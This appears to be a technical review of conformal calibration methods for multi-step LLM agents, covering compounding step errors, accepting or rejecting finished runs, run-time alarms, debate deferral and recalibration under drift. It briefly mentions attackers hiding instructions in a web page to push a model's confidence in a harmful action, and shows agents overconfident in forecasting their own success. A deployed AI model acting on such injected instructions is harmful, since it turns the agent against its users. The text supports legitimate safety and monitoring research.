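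For Qwen, multiplying the step success rates predicts that 49.0% of runs are free of errors at step 20, but 62.2% were. At step 50, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual share 27.4%. Errors therefore clustered in the same episodes more than they would if they were independent. The predicted 49.0% corresponds to an average step error rate of about 3.5%. At that rate, the union bound on the share of runs with an error by step 20 is about 70%, compared with 51% under independence and the actual 38%.

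Part of the clustering comes from difficult chores. To separate this from errors that lead to further errors, the researchers ran each chore several times and compared runs of the same chore. The remaining correlation between a step's success and an error-free past depended heavily on how steps were labeled. For Qwen, it was 0.04 when a step only had to avoid lengthening the plan and 0.40 when it had to make progress. For Llama, the values were 0.02, which could be chance, and 0.27. To tighten a bound using dependence, a developer has to measure the dependence with the same labels that define the guarantee.

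### Recovery, retries and running out of steps

The usual shortcut for inferring episode failures from step errors is to assume that one bad step ruins the episode. Here is what happened in ALFWorld after a first error.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 512 | 416 |
| Episodes that succeeded | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Episodes with at least one error | 201 | 258 |
| Stated confidence in the action at the first error | 86% | 84% |
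| Remaining plan later back to its length before the error | 60% | 63% |
| Success after an error | 10.0% | 7.8% |

Both models usually undid the damage, yet few of these episodes succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their step budget on repairs. This is plausible, but the table doesn't show it, because difficult chores could cause both the errors and the failures.

An episode can also fail without any step error. Going by the reported rates, about 68 of Qwen's 249 failed episodes contain none. An agent that keeps looking around the room never lengthens its plan, so it makes no labeled error, but it eventually runs out of steps. With this label, a bound on step errors can therefore overstate the failure rate, because some episodes recover from errors, or understate it, because others stall without an error.

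Retries also change the calculation. If an agent may call a tool twice, the call fails only when both attempts fail, whereas a chain of two necessary steps fails when either does. Correlated errors therefore make the chain fail less often but the retried call fail more often. In Li's example, two steps each fail 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one step fails in 9.75% of cases and both fail in 0.25%. With a correlation of about 0.3, the chance that at least one fails falls to 8.3%, and the chance that both fail rises to 1.7%. A second attempt with the same model and the same misleading input may thus add much less protection than the step error rate suggests.

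### Asking the agent about the whole episode

Instead of combining step rates, a developer could ask the agent how likely it is to finish the task. Lin and colleagues also tried this, asking the models at every step how confident they were in the current action and in the whole task.

In ALFWorld, Qwen's forecast for the task was 12 percentage points too low on average over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Its confidence in single actions was too low throughout. Llama's forecast was 30 points too high early on and 83 points too high at the end. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, answered 300 questions that required looking up facts, taking at most six steps on each. It was right 71.7% of the time but overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early on. The long-episode results come only from the small models and may not carry over to stronger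 ones.

Averaging over steps can hide such errors. On the same 300 questions, Qwen2.5-32B's forecast was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating the forecasts of all steps together reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A monitor that stops an agent late in an episode would therefore rely on the least accurate forecasts.

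In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the forecast did. The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a random checkpoint from a successful episode above one from a failed episode, so guessing would score 0.5. The step count scored 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while the forecasts scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's forecasts usually gave a higher chance of success to checkpoints from episodes that went on to fail.

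Multiplying the stated confidences for each step doesn't give a reliable confidence for the whole episode either. In tests on chains of four independent questions, calibration error was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one setting with measurable dependence between steps, compounded overconfidence accounted for 0.47 of the overestimate and dependence for only 0.05. Conformal calibration can correct the overconfidence at each step, but it doesn't measure the dependence between steps.

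### A two-stage test on network attacks

Li tested two separately calibrated stages for classifying network traffic. A language model first sorts traffic into five categories, such as normal use or a denial-of-service attack, then picks one of four variants of the attack. Li split a 10% error budget equally between the stages and ran each of six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on both of two datasets.

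Mean joint coverage was 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the combinations. One combination reached only 89.4%, just below the 90% target, which a marginal guarantee allows. On one dataset, the two stages' errors hardly overlapped and about 10% of cases failed, so the union bound was almost exact. On the other, about 5% failed, both because the stages missed less often than allowed and because their errors overlapped.

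The test is weaker evidence about real mistakes than these figures suggest. Before the main test, every second-stage model picked the right variant on at least 99.9% of held-out cases, so most of the roughly 4–5% of misses at that stage were probably correct answers whose confidence fell below the threshold. The prediction sets almost always contained either one label or none. The joint test also included only traffic from a single attack category in each dataset, so it didn't measure false alarms on normal traffic.

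Li then examined how much a developer gains by using labelled cases to audit the dependence between the stages. The direct method counts the cases in which either stage missed and puts a confidence bound on the rate of such cases. This bound averaged 8.6%, 13.7% tighter than the 10% budget. The modular method bounds each stage's error rate separately, adds the bounds, and subtracts a cautious estimate of how often both stages missed. The separate bounds added up to 10.6%, and subtracting the certified overlap of 0.7 points gave 9.9%, only 0.6% tighter than the budget.

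These gains required large audits of 3,500 and 1,376 test cases. With 397 and 109 cases, the direct bound averaged 12.4%, worse than the budget. A developer can't certify any overlap until the audit contains at least one case where both stages missed. If that happens in 0.1% of cases, the developer needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The direct audit also needs complete runs with labels for both stages. A developer who has these can use them to test or calibrate the agent, so the modular result is relevant to developers who have only separate statistics.

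The labels in Li's original design created a false gain. The second-stage label was a fixed renaming of the first, so an error at one stage almost guaranteed an error at the other. The measured correlation was 0.78, and an estimate that used it was 37% below the budget. With a separate second task, the average correlation fell to 0.30 and the reduction fell to 14%.

Using a different model for the second stage barely changed the correlation between the two stages' errors. On the dataset with strong dependence, the correlation was 0.51 either way, and it vanished when Li shuffled the cases between stages. The errors coincided because some traffic was difficult for every model, so buying the two stages from different vendors wouldn't have made their errors independent.

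### Why pairs of steps are not enough

The error rates and the overlap determine the joint risk exactly for two stages, but not for three or more, even when the overlap of every pair is known. Li proves this with two invented pipelines. In both, each of three stages fails half the time and every pair fails together 27% of the time. The pipelines differ in how often all three stages fail together, so their joint risks differ.

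| Number of stages that fail | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| One | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 27% |

At least one stage fails in 73% of cases in pipeline A and 96% in pipeline B. In both pipelines, the correlation between failures is 0.08 for every pair of stages. If the stages failed independently, at least one would fail in 87.5% of cases.

The gap is this large because the stages fail so often. For three stages, the remaining uncertainty can't exceed the smallest probability that any two of them fail together, so it is small when errors are rare. It grows again in a long episode. If the 50-step agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, and every pair of steps goes wrong together in 0.1% of episodes (ten times as often as under independence), the chance of at least one error can still be anywhere from 8.5% to 45.1%. It is lowest when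 every episode with an error has five or six of them, and highest when 0.1% of episodes go wrong at every step and another 45% contain a single error.

To get a valid upper bound on the risk, the developer adds up the error rates, links the steps into a tree (a network with no loops), and subtracts only the overlaps along its links. For 50 steps there are 49 links, so the bound is 50% − 49 × 0.1% = 45.1%, the high end of the range. Subtracting every pairwise overlap instead gives a lower bound when there are more than two steps. If three steps always fail together, 1% of the time, that calculation gives 3% − 3% = 0, although the true risk is 1%. Li's preprint proves that the tree bound is valid for any number of stages, but its experiments stop at two, where there is only one overlap to subtract.

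## Calibrating on complete agent runs

A developer who has labels for complete runs can calibrate on those runs directly instead of adding up the error rates of separate steps. Sequence-level calibration does this for planners, but it needs a correct action labelled at every step. An agent that searches for documents, calls tools and writes an answer may have no single correct search query, and it is easier to judge afterwards whether the run went wrong. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) use such judgements to decide which finished runs a system should accept.

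### Accepting or rejecting a finished run

Suppose an office assistant looks up a catering contract, calls a price calculator and writes an answer. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1 from a check that can run while the agent works. The check may be the search engine's confidence, a tool's error flag or a verifier's rating of how well the documents support the answer. The default run score is

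S = 1 − (1−S₁)(1−S₂)…(1−S_T).

Step scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05 give 1 − 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.40. If each score were the true chance that its step fails, and failures were independent, the result would be the chance that at least one step fails. The guarantee doesn't depend on either condition.

Calibration then has four steps.

1. The developer collects n complete runs and computes their scores.
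2. A person or an automatic check marks each step as failed or not, and a run counts as failed if any of its steps did.
3. At threshold λ, the system accepts every run with a score of at most λ. The loss is 1 for a run that is both accepted and failed, and 0 otherwise.
4. The developer picks the largest λ for which (accepted failures + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target α.

With 500 runs and a 5% target, 501 × 0.05 = 25.05, which permits at most 24 accepted failures. The developer can therefore set the threshold just below the 25th-lowest score among the failed runs. In an invented example, 100 of the 500 runs failed, and the 25th-lowest score among them is 0.46. If 320 runs score below 0.46, the system would have accepted all of them, including 24 failures. It would also accept the new run, which has a score of 0.40.

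The proof is the same as for conformal risk control, with exchangeable runs as the cases. The threshold only determines what happens to a finished run, so it doesn't change the run's score or label, and accepting more runs can't lower the loss.

The 5% bound is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs. If the runs are independent, a developer who uses this threshold can be 99% sure only that at most about 7.5% of new runs will be accepted failures. To be 99% sure that the rate is at most 5%, the developer can allow only 13 accepted failures among the 500 runs instead of 24.

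The default score also penalises long runs. Ten steps with a score of 0.05 each give 0.40, but fifty such steps give 0.92, so the system may reject a long run in which every step looks safe. Opoku and Banahene offer an alternative, a weighted average, but it can hide a single bad step. For example, one score of 0.90 and nine scores of zero average 0.09.

The failure label is also strict, since a run with a bad search counts as failed even if the agent recovered. A developer who cares only about outcomes can label runs by their final result instead. The theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1 that doesn't fall when the system accepts more runs.

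### What the final answer hides

Judging only the final answer takes less work. Opoku and Banahene prove that this misses some failures. Let A be 1 if the system accepts a run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. A run fails if V or U is 1, so its failure label equals V + (1−V)U. Multiplying by A and averaging gives

P(accepted and failed) = P(accepted, answer visibly wrong) + P(accepted, answer looks right, earlier step failed).

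Calibration on final answers bounds only the first term. Suppose the assistant completes 1,000 runs and the system accepts 700. In 40 of the accepted runs the answer is visibly wrong, and in another 60 it looks right but comes from last year's contract. An audit of final answers would find accepted failures in 4% of the 1,000 runs, when the true figure is 10%.

The result follows almost directly from the definition of failure. If a bad search is harmless whenever the answer is right, the second term may contain no harm. The term matters when a tool call has effects of its own, such as sending an email, or when nobody can tell from the answer alone that it is wrong.

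A developer could keep a score based on the final answer and calibrate it against labels for the whole run. The bound would then cover failures in earlier steps, provided the runs are exchangeable. Also scoring the earlier steps can help the system separate good runs from bad ones more accurately, and so accept more runs at the same target.

### The failure rate among accepted runs

In the example with 500 runs, accepted failures make up 4.8% of all runs (24 of 500) but 7.5% of accepted runs (24 of 320). The calibration rule bounds only the first rate. An owner who receives an accepted answer probably cares more about the second, which can be as high as the target divided by the share of runs the system accepts.

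| Share of runs accepted | Highest failure rate among them at a 5% target |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 64% | 7.8% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

A system that rejects 95% of runs can therefore meet a 5% target even if every run it accepts has failed. The same arithmetic applied to the kitchen robot's unassisted actions.

To bound the failure rate among accepted runs, the developer can fix the threshold and test it on new runs. If it again accepts 320 runs and 24 of them fail, an ordinary binomial bound gives 99% confidence that fewer than 12% of accepted runs fail.

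### Actions that rejection cannot undo

The calibration rule assigns zero loss to every rejected run, whatever the agent did before the rejection. In the example, the system rejected 76 of the 100 failed runs. If the agent had already sent a wrong cancellation notice in each of those 100 runs, 20% of all runs would have done damage, even though accepted failures are bounded at 5%. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the system applies it after the notice has gone out.

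The procedure therefore suits agents that produce only an answer or a draft. For other agents, the developer can hold emails in a queue or let the agent work on a copy of the files, then send the emails or apply the changes only if the run is accepted. The developer can also decide whether to accept the run just before the first irreversible action. The score then has to be computed from the steps before that action, and the failure label has to include what the action would have done.

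The developer must also decide what happens after a rejection. Opoku and Banahene suggest handing the case to a person, calling a safer tool or searching again. If the agent tries again, the calibration runs must include the second attempt, just as they must include the rewriting of rejected claims.

### An alarm during the run

ToolChain-CRC also has an alarm that can stop a run early. The alarm tracks a score that starts at 1. Each step multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if the step is risky and below 1 if it is safe, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/δ. The factors must be chosen so that, while risk is acceptable, the score does not grow on average, given everything that has happened so far. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever sounding a false alarm to δ.

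With a 5% risk level and δ = 5%, the alarm sounds when the account reaches 20. One way to set the factors is to multiply the account by 5.6 after a failed step and by 0.76 after a clean step. Two failures at the start then raise the account to 31, which triggers the alarm. After ten clean steps, the account is down to 0.06, and it takes four failures in a row to reach 20. A single failure cannot trigger the alarm by itself, even if the agent deletes the wrong folder.

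The theorem limits false alarms but not missed ones, so an alarm that never sounds would satisfy it. The account also requires each step's risk while the agent is still working, when the scores are available but the audited labels are not. The false-alarm limit fails if the scores are too high on safe steps, and the alarm does not sound if they are too low on dangerous ones.

Interrupting a run can also invalidate the calibrated threshold. If the alarm ends the run and a person takes over, the system accepts no run that it would otherwise have rejected, so accepted failures can't increase and the bound still holds. If the alarm makes the agent search again and continue, the run enters situations that the calibration runs never contained, so the developer needs calibration runs with the alarm switched on.

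### When new runs differ from the old ones

Document collections, tools and users change, and new runs may then no longer be exchangeable with the calibration runs. The drift extension gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. It describes each run by features of the request, the documents, the tool calls and the response, and the weight falls off exponentially with distance. If the weights wᵢ sum to 1, the effective sample size is

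n_eff = 1/(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Five hundred equal weights count as 500 runs, but if 50 runs share all the weight equally, the calibration set is worth only 50.

The weighted share of accepted failures must stay below the target α by a margin of √(ln(m/δ)/(2n_eff)), where m is the number of thresholds considered. With probability at least 1−δ, the true rate is then at most α + L·W, where W is the distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs, and L limits how fast risk can change with that distance. Neither L nor W is known in practice, and the features may not capture a new kind of failure. Opoku and Banahene therefore call the result approximate and recommend reporting the estimated terms as a warning.

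The margin alone can exceed the target. In the most realistic test, the target was 8% and the effective sample size averaged about 321. With 95% confidence and only four candidate thresholds, the margin is 8.3 percentage points, so no threshold would qualify, and the theorem can't account for the good result in that test. In an audit of a different test, the estimated margin, including the drift term, had a median of 67.5 percentage points after the change.

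### Results with scripted agents

Opoku and Banahene ran all their tests with a target of 8% and made searching and tool use harder partway through. Two tests were pure simulations, and the others used SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows accepted failures after the change as a share of all runs.

| Test | Final answer only | Run score, no drift weights | Full method | Full method's rejection or intervention rate |
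|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 67.7% |
| Simulated search and tools | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 85.2% |
| SQuAD search | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| SQuAD question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58.1% |
| SQuAD "live" agent | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 86.4% |

The intervention rates in the first two rows cover the whole test, including the part before the change. Repeating the two simulations with 20 random seeds gave the same pattern. The final-answer rule averaged 11.0% and 10.2%, and the full method averaged 1.9% and 0.5%.

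In the first four tests, nearly all the improvement came from scoring the whole run. In the question-answering test, a rule that scored only the search was about as safe (0.9%) but intervened in 77.6% of runs, compared with 55.0% for the run score without drift weights. In the live test, however, the run score without drift weights allowed almost three times the target, so scoring the search and the tools was not enough once the tasks had changed.

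The live test also shows the difference between the two failure rates. These counts are per 1,000 tasks after the change.

| Rule | Accepted | Accepted and failed | Accepted and sound | Failure rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 436 | 355 | 81 | 81% |
| Full method | 136 | 55 | 81 | 40% |

The search failed in 91.4% of these tasks, so at most 86 in 1,000 runs could have been sound. Both rules accepted about 81 of these sound runs, and the full method rejected 300 more failures, apparently without rejecting more sound runs. This is a large improvement, but two in five of the runs it accepted had still failed, even though the test met its 8% target.

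These agents were scripts that retrieved passages and called fixed tools, with failures built into the test. None used a commercial language model. Opoku and Banahene chose this design so that others could reproduce the results, and they list tests with production agents as future work. The experiments show that the procedure works when the step scores respond to the failures. It is still unknown how well the scores available for a real agent would respond to its failures.

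### Early stopping with an error budget

Some agents decide after each search whether to answer or search again. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calibrates this decision with a method called MiCP. At each turn the model writes 15 answers, and the program groups those with the same meaning. If the answers agree closely enough to meet a first threshold, the agent stops. It returns every group so far whose share of the answers exceeds a second threshold. An agent that uses all its turns adds the label "Can't Answer" to the set it returns.

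An agent may stop before any correct answer has appeared. To limit this error, MiCP calibrates each turn's stopping threshold on questions that still lack a correct answer, and gives each turn a share of the error budget. Suppose 30% of questions never get a correct answer and the target is 10%. Wrong early stops may then occur on at most 3% of all questions. If 50% of questions lack a correct answer at the first turn and 40% at the second, the agent may wrongly stop on 2% of the first group and 5% of the second, which are 1% and 2% of all questions. MiCP chooses this split by a search on separate data.

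Zhou and colleagues tested three small or older models on five question sets, with 300 calibration questions per set and at most three turns. Coverage was at or above the target in nearly all cases. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 1.8 to 2.7 turns across the question sets, while GPT-4o-mini saved no turns on one set. The answer sets were often too large to act on, averaging between 6 and 43 answers for Qwen, depending on the question set.

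Coverage here also doesn't guarantee that the set contains a correct answer. Suppose the agent finds a correct answer to 60% of questions and the set retains it for 90% of those. If the agent runs out of turns on each of the other 40%, "Can't Answer" counts as correct for those. Reported coverage is then 94%, although only 54% of the sets contain a correct answer.

### One score for a pipeline

Kotte's method, PASC, scores each pipeline run by its highest nonconformity score at any stage and calibrates one threshold for all stages. Ren and colleagues had already used this worst-step score for robot plans in 2023, with the same guarantee, although Kotte presents it as the first such reduction for pipelines.

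On the three-stage news pipeline, with 1,000 calibration sentences and a 10% error target, PASC reported joint coverage of 96.4%, compared with 93.4% for an equally divided error budget. The higher coverage isn't clearly an advantage, because without ties a calibrated threshold should give average coverage at most a tenth of a percentage point above 90%. PASC's coverage was also 96.4% at a 5% target and didn't vary between the five splits, which suggests that many scores were tied. At a 20% target, PASC's coverage was 76.6%, below the required 80%, while the divided budget gave 88.7%.

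First-stage coverage was 86.0% in Kotte's original split, at a 90% target, but averaged 90.2% after Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and divided them at random. The original two groups probably weren't exchangeable, which may explain the shortfall.

### Agents that debate before acting

Several language models can answer the same question, read each other's arguments and revise their answers. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) calibrate the group's combined output instead of each model's. After each round of debate, the system averages the models' stated probabilities for each option and applies split conformal prediction to the averages. It acts if the prediction set contains exactly one answer and otherwise passes the set to a person.

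Three models debated 4,158 multiple-choice test questions over four rounds. In 586 cases they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. At a 5% error target, the final prediction set contained more than one option in 81.9% of these cases, so the system would have asked a person. It would also have asked in 31.9% of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer. A plain rule that acts only when the top option's average probability reaches 0.95 did about as well, asking in 79.4% of the wrong-answer cases and 26.8% of the right-answer cases. The conformal version adds a coverage guarantee and a list of plausible answers for the person.

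The averages combine subjects with very different results. In law, the system flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements but also 95.9% of the right ones, so it asked about nearly everything. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of 35 wrong agreements. The models already agreed on the right answer to about 93% of the mathematics questions, so sets with a single answer were almost enough to reach 95% coverage.

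The guarantee holds at any round the developer fixes in advance, but not for a system that stops the debate and acts as soon as only one answer remains. On a set of logic questions, the sole remaining answer was right 91.0% of the time when it came in the first round and 80.7% when it came in the third. Calibrating on each debate's worst round would extend the guarantee to early stopping, as calibrating on the worst view does for an exploring robot.

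*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), from the same group, presents a second method, which bounds the chance of acting wrongly at any round. The system finds the 128, 256 or 512 past debates most similar to the current one, takes the share that were right, and subtracts allowances for sampling error and for differences between the debates. It acts if the result is high enough. The proof assumes that similar debates have similar success rates and that the two numbers describing a debate omit little that matters.

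This method also bounds errors among the answers it acts on, but the error rates permitted in the tests were loose. Even with 512 past debates, the sampling allowance is at least 7.6 percentage points, and the researchers reserve another 5 points for other errors, so the method can't certify a wrong-action rate below about 12.6%. In the main tests, the permitted rates ranged from 22% to 77%. On every question set, the permitted rate was higher than the final-round error rate, so a system that always acted after the last round would also have met it.

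The measured results were much better than the bounds. On one set of difficult reasoning tasks, the system acted in 84.4% of cases and was right in 96.4% of those. On 756 multi-step puzzles, it acted wrongly in only 2.7% of cases, but it acted in just 9.0%, so about 30% of its actions were wrong. On the four main question sets, a plain confidence cut-off tuned to act as often as the system had an accuracy within half a percentage point of the system's.

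### Certifying repeated answers

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a way to measure an agent's reliability without seeing inside it. The developer asks the agent each question several times, say, ten, and takes the most common answer. A person then checks this answer for 50 to 100 questions. The agent's reliability level is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number of questions checked. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on school mathematics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 66.5% on a broad knowledge test.

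The level is cautious only on average. If 47 of 50 answers are right, the level is 47/51, or 92%, but a developer who wants to be 99% confident in the accuracy they claim can claim only about 81%. Despite the paper's title, its experiments used single questions. An agent that sends emails can't safely repeat a task ten times outside a test environment, and repeated runs may agree because they all make the same mistake.

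The methods differ mainly in the labels they need and the event they bound.

| Method | Labels needed | Event bounded |
|---|---|---|
| ToolChain-CRC | Whether each complete run failed | The system accepts a failed run |
| MiCP | Correct final answer | The set omits a correct answer the model found, or omits "Can't Answer" when it found none |
| PASC | Correct answer at every stage | At least one stage's set omits the correct answer |
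| Pooled debate | Correct final answer | The set at a fixed round omits the correct answer |
| Local bounds for debate | Correct final answer | The system acts on a wrong answer |
| Repeated answers | A person's check of the top answer | The top answer is wrong |

ToolChain-CRC is the most adaptable for an agent that changes files or sends messages, because its failure label can include damage done during the run. Its bound still applies only to the runs it accepts.

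### Finding the step that ruined a run

A run label shows that something went wrong but not where. Conformal error attribution narrows the search to a set of steps. The goal is to find the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The calibration cases are failed runs in which a person has marked the decisive step. A model gives every step a blame score, and the nonconformity score of a run is one minus the blame score of the marked step. Split conformal prediction then sets a threshold from these nonconformity scores. With 99 failed runs and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.85, the prediction set for a new failed run contains every step with a blame score of at least 0.15. In a 12-step run, the set might contain only steps 4 and 7, so the developer would read just those two.

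The guarantee holds on average over failed runs of the same kind, so a new version of the agent that fails in new ways needs new labels. It also depends on each failure having a decisive step. If the assistant misreads both the price and the number of meals, and either mistake alone would spoil the comparison, correcting only one doesn't make the run succeed. The developer has to exclude such runs or define the label differently. Marking the decisive step is also laborious, because the surest way to check it is to correct that step and rerun the rest of the task.

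The set can also guide repairs. If the agent restarts from the earliest step in the set, it redoes the decisive step in at least 90% of failed runs, on average. This requires a saved copy of the state before that step. Restarting doesn't guarantee that the second attempt succeeds, and it can't unsend an email that the first attempt sent.

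## Keeping the guarantee valid after deployment

Suppose an office assistant has a threshold calibrated on 500 complete runs, and its owner then uses the assistant for a year. Four kinds of change can break the exchangeability between the old and new runs, which the guarantee depends on.

- The tasks or tools change. A supplier redesigns its contracts, or the search tool starts returning shorter excerpts.
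- The model changes. The developer fine-tunes it, edits the prompt or moves to a new version, and the same request now gets different scores.
- The calibrated rule changes which situations arise. Colleagues who get a question back after every vague request learn to write differently.
- Somebody chooses inputs to defeat the score, for example by hiding instructions in a web page so that the model gives a harmful action high confidence.

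Sequence-level calibration deals with the third problem within an episode, because an episode matches its reference run until the first miss. It doesn't account for people changing their behaviour between episodes.

### How far the error rate can rise

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With the threshold fixed, "this episode contains an error" is one such event, so

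error rate in deployment ≤ error rate in calibration conditions + total variation distance.

If the threshold keeps errors at or below 5% on average and the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is 0.10, errors in deployment are at most 15% on average. This bound holds regardless of what changed.

Sometimes a developer can work out an upper limit on the distance. For example, if 90% of requests are of the old kind and 10% are new, the distance is at most 0.10. Usually this isn't possible, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes it as impractical to estimate the distance without the two probability densities. Long agent runs almost never repeat exactly, so 500 old runs and 500 new ones will have none in common even if nothing has changed. A developer can train a classifier to tell old runs from new ones. If it succeeds, the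 distance must be large, but failure doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

Only changes in the correct answers' nonconformity scores affect coverage, and these are much easier to estimate. But estimating them requires labels for new runs, and a developer who has those labels can use them to recalibrate.

Small changes also accumulate over long episodes. Suppose a model update changes the distribution of the next step, given the same history, by at most 0.01 in total variation distance. We can then pair old and new runs so that, as long as they have matched so far, they agree on the next step with probability at least 99%. Over 50 steps they stay identical with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the distance between the distributions of whole episodes can be as high as 0.395. An update that is hard to detect in single-step tests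 can therefore raise the guaranteed limit on the error rate for 50-step episodes from 5% to 44.5%.

### A classifier moved to another network

Li tested such a change directly in a study of network traffic. Li fine-tuned and calibrated six models on one of two datasets, then ran them on the other with the same weights and threshold. Both datasets had the same five traffic categories. Li tested both directions, which gave 12 combinations of model and direction with 2,000 cases each.

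Miscoverage was 100% in all 12. The target was 10%, so by the bound above, the distance between the two kinds of traffic must be around 0.9 or more. Yet the models' top choices were right in 0.6% to 78% of cases. Calibration had set a very strict threshold because the models were almost certain of the right category on familiar traffic. They were less certain on unfamiliar traffic, even when they were right. For one model, a category needed a confidence of 0.988 to enter the set, but the highest confidence the model gave to any correct category was 0.866.

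The failure was easy to see without labels, because between 96% and 100% of the prediction sets were empty. An empty set is always a miss, so with a target miss rate of 10%, at most one set in ten should be empty. If the cases were independent, the probability of five empty sets in a row would be at most 1 in 100,000. A system that passes empty sets to a person would have deferred almost every decision, which is inconvenient but mostly safe.

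Other agents may get no such warning. In the microwave example, an option needed a confidence of 0.10 to enter the set, and the highest-scoring of the five options always has at least 0.20, so that robot's sets can never be empty. Even in Li's test, one model produced non-empty sets in roughly 86 of 2,000 cases in one direction, and all of those sets contained only wrong categories.

### Giving recent runs more weight

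One remedy for gradual change is to let recent calibration runs count for more. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) replaces the ordinary quantile with a weighted one. Each calibration case i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the developer fixes in advance, and the new case gets weight 1. Dividing by the total gives w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ). The threshold is the smallest score at which the weights of the cases at or below it add up to at least 1−α. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes out the result,

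coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, every dᵢ is zero, and the weights cost no coverage.

They reduce precision. For example, in a set of 400 calibration runs where a tool changed 50 runs ago, the distance dᵢ is 0.20 for runs before the change and zero for later ones.

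| Weight of each run relative to the next newer one | Weight on runs before the change | Possible loss of coverage | Smallest usable error target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 87% | 17.5 points | 0.25% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 11.8 points | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 1.5 points | 5.0% |

Quickly reducing the weight of runs as they age protects against the change but rules out strict targets, however many old runs the developer has kept. If the tool changed after the last calibration run, every run is out of date and no choice of weights helps. The distances are also as hard to know as before. ToolChain-CRC's drift extension, which weights runs by similarity instead of age, has the same difficulty.

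### Adjusting the threshold after every episode

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't try to measure the change. It raises the threshold after a miss, so that later prediction sets are larger, and lowers it slightly after a success. If qₜ is the threshold for episode t, missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size,

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(missₜ − α).

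Adding up these changes over T episodes gives

average miss rate − α = (q_{T+1} − q₁)/(ηT).

When scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. If it rises above 1, the set contains every candidate, so there are no misses and the threshold comes back down. If it falls below 0, the set is empty, so every episode is a miss and the threshold goes back up. The numerator is therefore at most 1+η in absolute value. With η = 0.05, the average miss rate over 1,000 episodes is within 2.1 percentage points of the target, whatever the sequence of tasks.

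Controlling the long-run miss rate guarantees very little about any one episode. A rule that includes every candidate in nine of every ten episodes and none in the tenth has a long-run miss rate of 10%. With the numbers above and a 10% target, an agent that updates its threshold can miss 23 times in a row before the threshold passes 1. If the agent updates the threshold after every step rather than after every episode, a 10% miss rate allows an average of four misses in each 40-step episode, and every episode may contain at least one.

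The method also depends on detecting every miss. When the assistant asks a person, the answer supplies the label, but when it acts alone, an error may go unnoticed. If the method counts unnoticed misses as successes, it keeps lowering the threshold, which shrinks the sets and leads the assistant to act alone even more often.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, tested adaptive conformal inference on 160 streams of questions, which they had reordered by the model's confidence to simulate sudden changes. In 135 streams, the share of released answers that were wrong exceeded the error budget at some point. The method was not designed to keep that share within the budget throughout, but an organisation with a contract to meet may well need one that does.

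### Recalibrating as labelled runs accumulate

A developer who collects new labels every week will want to recalibrate every week. Each new threshold can have a dataset-conditional guarantee with 90% confidence, but the chance that all of them meet the target is lower. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro prove in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) that, with the usual corrections, the true miss rate will exceed the target infinitely often as the calibration set grows without limit.

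Their guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that with probability at least 1−δ, the thresholds for all calibration sizes meet the target simultaneously. The procedure picks the least cautious threshold whose average loss on the calibration cases is at most α − γₙ. The safety margin γₙ shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), and they prove that no faster-shrinking margin would work. This table uses a 10% target to illustrate the formulas they compare.

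| Labelled runs | Misses allowed, marginal guarantee | Misses allowed, 90% confidence at this size only | Misses allowed, 90% confidence at every size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 39 | 23 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 76 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 932 | 884 |

The added penalty for looking at any time is modest once there are a few hundred runs. With fewer than 53 runs, no threshold is usable.

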